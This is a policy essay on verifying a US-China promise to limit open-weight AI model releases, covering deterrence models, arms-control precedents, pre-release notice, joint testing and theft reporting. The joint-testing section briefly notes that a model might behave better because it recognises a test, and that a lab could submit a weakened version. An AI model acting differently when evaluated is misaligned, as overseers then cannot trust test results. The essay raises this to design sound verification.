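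Where a treaty makes a government responsible for every publication of covered weights, investigators only have to trace the file. If they succeed 80 per cent of the time, a penalty of about 1.3 times the gain from cheating is enough to deter it. But this simple formula ignores the chance that an honest government will be punished because thieves published its weights. In Baliga and colleagues' model, deterrence depends on the difference between a government's risk of punishment if it cheats and its risk if it doesn't. If thieves would publish the weights in 10 per cent of years anyway, the multiple rises to 1.4, and if they would do so in half of all years, it rises to 2.5. Strict responsibility therefore works best when laboratories protect their weights well.

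Baliga and colleagues also find that a defender does better by committing in advance to retaliate, though not after every signal. In their example, commitment raises the probability of retaliation after the clearest signal from 50 to 75 per cent and ends retaliation after an ambiguous one. They use this to criticise a proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory. A release agreement could likewise fix automatic penalties for an upload that a government licensed or that came from a company's official account, and require an investigation if the file was anonymous. In the model, adding a milder penalty can backfire, because the defender will be tempted to use it instead of the severe one. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, find that a defender that attributes attacks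 imperfectly can still sometimes deter them by signalling its ability to retaliate.

### Why governments rarely limit arms

Governments seldom get as far as punishing a breach, because they seldom agree on limits. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the conflict between transparency and security, which Harack and colleagues also describe. Two sides cannot reach a deal if any monitoring that would reassure one side would also give it a military advantage over the other.

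After the First World War, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could find them and rivals had time to respond. American officials considered them "easy to count and difficult to hide". But civilian factories could switch to making military aircraft, and only inspections could have exposed this. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

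Naval limits were easy to monitor because battleships were easy to see and took years to build in public view. A published model is even easier to see, but it doesn't take years to build in public view. Large training runs take months, but from outside they can look like ordinary commercial computing, much as aircraft factories looked like ordinary commercial plants.

Coe and Vaynman's model shows what follows. Leaving out the cost of cheating and the discount for delay, a deal without inspections is possible if

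[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × T.

Here λ is the chance that cheating succeeds within one period, say a month, and τ is the chance that the other side notices an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what both countries together save by having a deal, and T is the advantage a country gains if its cheating succeeds. For an upload, λ is close to 1, because the file is public within hours. The condition then becomes S ≥ T, and τ drops out because the other side has no chance to catch the upload halfway, however closely it watches the internet.

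For a ten-month training run, λ might be 0.1. With a 5 per cent chance of detection each month, S has to be only about 0.7 times T. With a 40 per cent chance, which would probably take inspections, it has to be about 0.2 times T. But the model assumes that everyone learns immediately when cheating has succeeded and who did it. A laboratory could quietly use a secretly trained model for years, and an uploader can stay anonymous, so the real conditions are harder to meet for both promises.

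In this model, T, the payoff from cheating, is probably small for a state that uploads its weights, because its rival gets them too. This gives a promise not to release weights an advantage over limits on training, since a limit can survive with little monitoring when states aren't very tempted to break it.

The best precedent for training limits is the 1987 missile treaty. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. The two sides settled on less access. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of the others. Engineers would need to find something similar for data centres. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less threatening at sites that civilian firms own and that hold few other secrets, which would favour commercial data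 centres over military ones.

### Getting a warning before the upload

A promise not to release model weights would deter breaches better, and do more good, if the other side learned about a dangerous model before its weights were public. Governments could try three measures to make this happen.

#### Notice before release

Each government could promise that its laboratories will announce any open-weight release above an agreed size, perhaps 30 days in advance. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Moonshot voluntarily announced K3's release eleven days ahead, and the British and American institutes used that time to test its hacking ability. Thirty days would have been more comfortable, since CAISI needed about three weeks to assess GLM-5.2.

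A notice would reveal the company's launch date and something about the model's size. Competitors could then release their own model first or cut their prices. The other government would also learn which models to look at, including the ones the company would rather it ignored.

Thieves won't give notice of a release, and neither will a government that intends to deny it. But a notice rule would help if the agreement covered every model above a certain number of weights. Releasing such a model without notice would then be a breach, regardless of its abilities, though investigators would still have to find out who was responsible.

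Advance notice also doesn't stop a release by itself. The agreement would have to give the other government a right to object and specify what happens after an objection, and the company might still publish once the 30-day notice period ended.

#### A joint testing period

Both governments could use the notice period to test the model. Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar recommendation in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong argues that third parties should run repeatable tests on a model before its release, checking for abilities such as writing attack code. Cryptographic methods could show, without exposing the weights, that the tests took place.

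Testers would learn the model's strengths and weaknesses, and by asking it enough questions they could collect material for training a rival. The laboratory would learn what the testers were looking for. Knowing how to test for a dangerous ability can also help someone build it. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) suggests sharing techniques that improve safety far more than capability, for example one that improves safety by 25 per cent and capability by 2 per cent.

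A laboratory might submit a weakened version for testing and publish a stronger one. To prevent this, it could deposit a checksum of the file before testing, and anyone could check the published file against it. That would not help if the model behaved better because it recognised the test, a problem Dong also raises. Testers would also have to try retraining the model to remove its refusals, since downloaders could do the same.

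The burden of a testing period would fall mostly on China, whose companies publish most of their best models. American laboratories that keep their weights closed would have nothing to submit, so the promise would be hard to present as mutual. Beijing would probably ask for access to closed American models in return. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and they think such access should not even be on the agenda.

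#### Reporting a theft

If a laboratory discovers that someone has stolen its weights, its government could warn the other government before the weights appear online. The planned AI channel between the US and China is meant to let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report on Bessent's November speech by the Russian state agency Sputnik.

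Theft of weights may not count as an incident under the planned US-China channel. The analysts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal with AI agents breaking into websites, accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, and deliberate attacks. One of them, Paul Triolo, said that both countries would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and then a threshold for notifying each other about them. Triolo has elsewhere suggested that the governments define red lines around model theft, among other things, but MacCarthy and Schonander consider that too ambitious for now.

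The warning could include the stolen model's fingerprint, so that Hugging Face, ModelScope and large cloud companies could block matching files. Criminals sometimes allow time for this. The group that stole Mistral's code offered it for sale and threatened to publish it a week later. Blocking would slow the spread, although it wouldn't stop copying on file-sharing networks. The warning would also give software companies a few days' head start on repairs.

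Reporting a theft would reveal that a model exists and that its defences failed. The thief might also learn from the report that the victim has noticed, which is a serious problem when the other government is the most likely thief. Companies often discover thefts late or not at all. A government planning to upload weights and deny responsibility could also report a fake theft first as an excuse, so a report would be weak evidence of innocence unless access logs that a neutral body had stored beforehand supported it.

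### Should the two governments negotiate at all?

MacCarthy and Schonander argue against a negotiated limit on releases at this stage. They want the U.S.-China AI dialogue to be a regular exchange among technical experts, without concessions from either side. Release restrictions might come later, after the two sides have built some trust. They say pressing China to restrict open models now would be a mistake because Beijing would see it as a way of holding back its companies, and because it would contradict the American policy of encouraging open models at home. They offer the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons as a better example. Each country had its own reasons for that policy, and neither made it conditional on the other's.

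Events since July have weakened part of this case. In October China proposed licensing the export of weights from its largest models, and several Chinese companies have reduced their models' hacking ability or kept a flagship closed. Beijing is evidently willing to control weights when it writes the rules, but it may still refuse at Washington's request, and the automatic licences in its draft would let most open releases continue. The point about American policy still holds, because the United States has no rule against publishing weights and could not promise much without one. MacCarthy himself wants Washington to be able to ban dangerous open models, so the disagreement may be mainly about timing.

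Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the alternative "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other did, and binding agreements would be a bonus. This needs less verification, because a government that doesn't want to publish a dangerous model gains nothing by doing so. The gain in the deterrence formula is then zero or less, so no penalty is necessary.

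The argument holds only where each country's own interest is enough to stop it from releasing a model. Suppose a release brings the publishing country a benefit of 10 and losses of 6 from cyberattacks, and causes the other country losses of 8. The publisher goes ahead because 10 is more than 6. If it counted the other country's losses, it would hold back because the total harm is 14. Parallel restraint would prevent the releases that harm the publisher most, such as a model that finds flaws in the publisher's own power grid. A treaty would be needed for releases that benefit the publisher but do more harm than good overall, and those are the ones on which a government might cheat.

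Dong also doubts unverified pledges, saying they offer Washington "scant reassurance" however sincere they are. This objection is strong for safety work inside laboratories and for voluntary limits on training, because outsiders can't see either. It is weaker for releases, because American officials can check public websites to see whether China is still publishing its largest models, without needing Beijing's permission.

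They could not tell from those websites how long the restraint would last. China could approve a release tomorrow without breaking any promise, and the United States would learn of it only when the weights appeared. A promise to announce any policy change 30 days ahead would give some warning without requiring either country to accept a limit. This is compatible with Sheehan's argument, since one aim of parallel action is to let each side know what the other is doing. The promise would give warning only of changes that a government was willing to announce.
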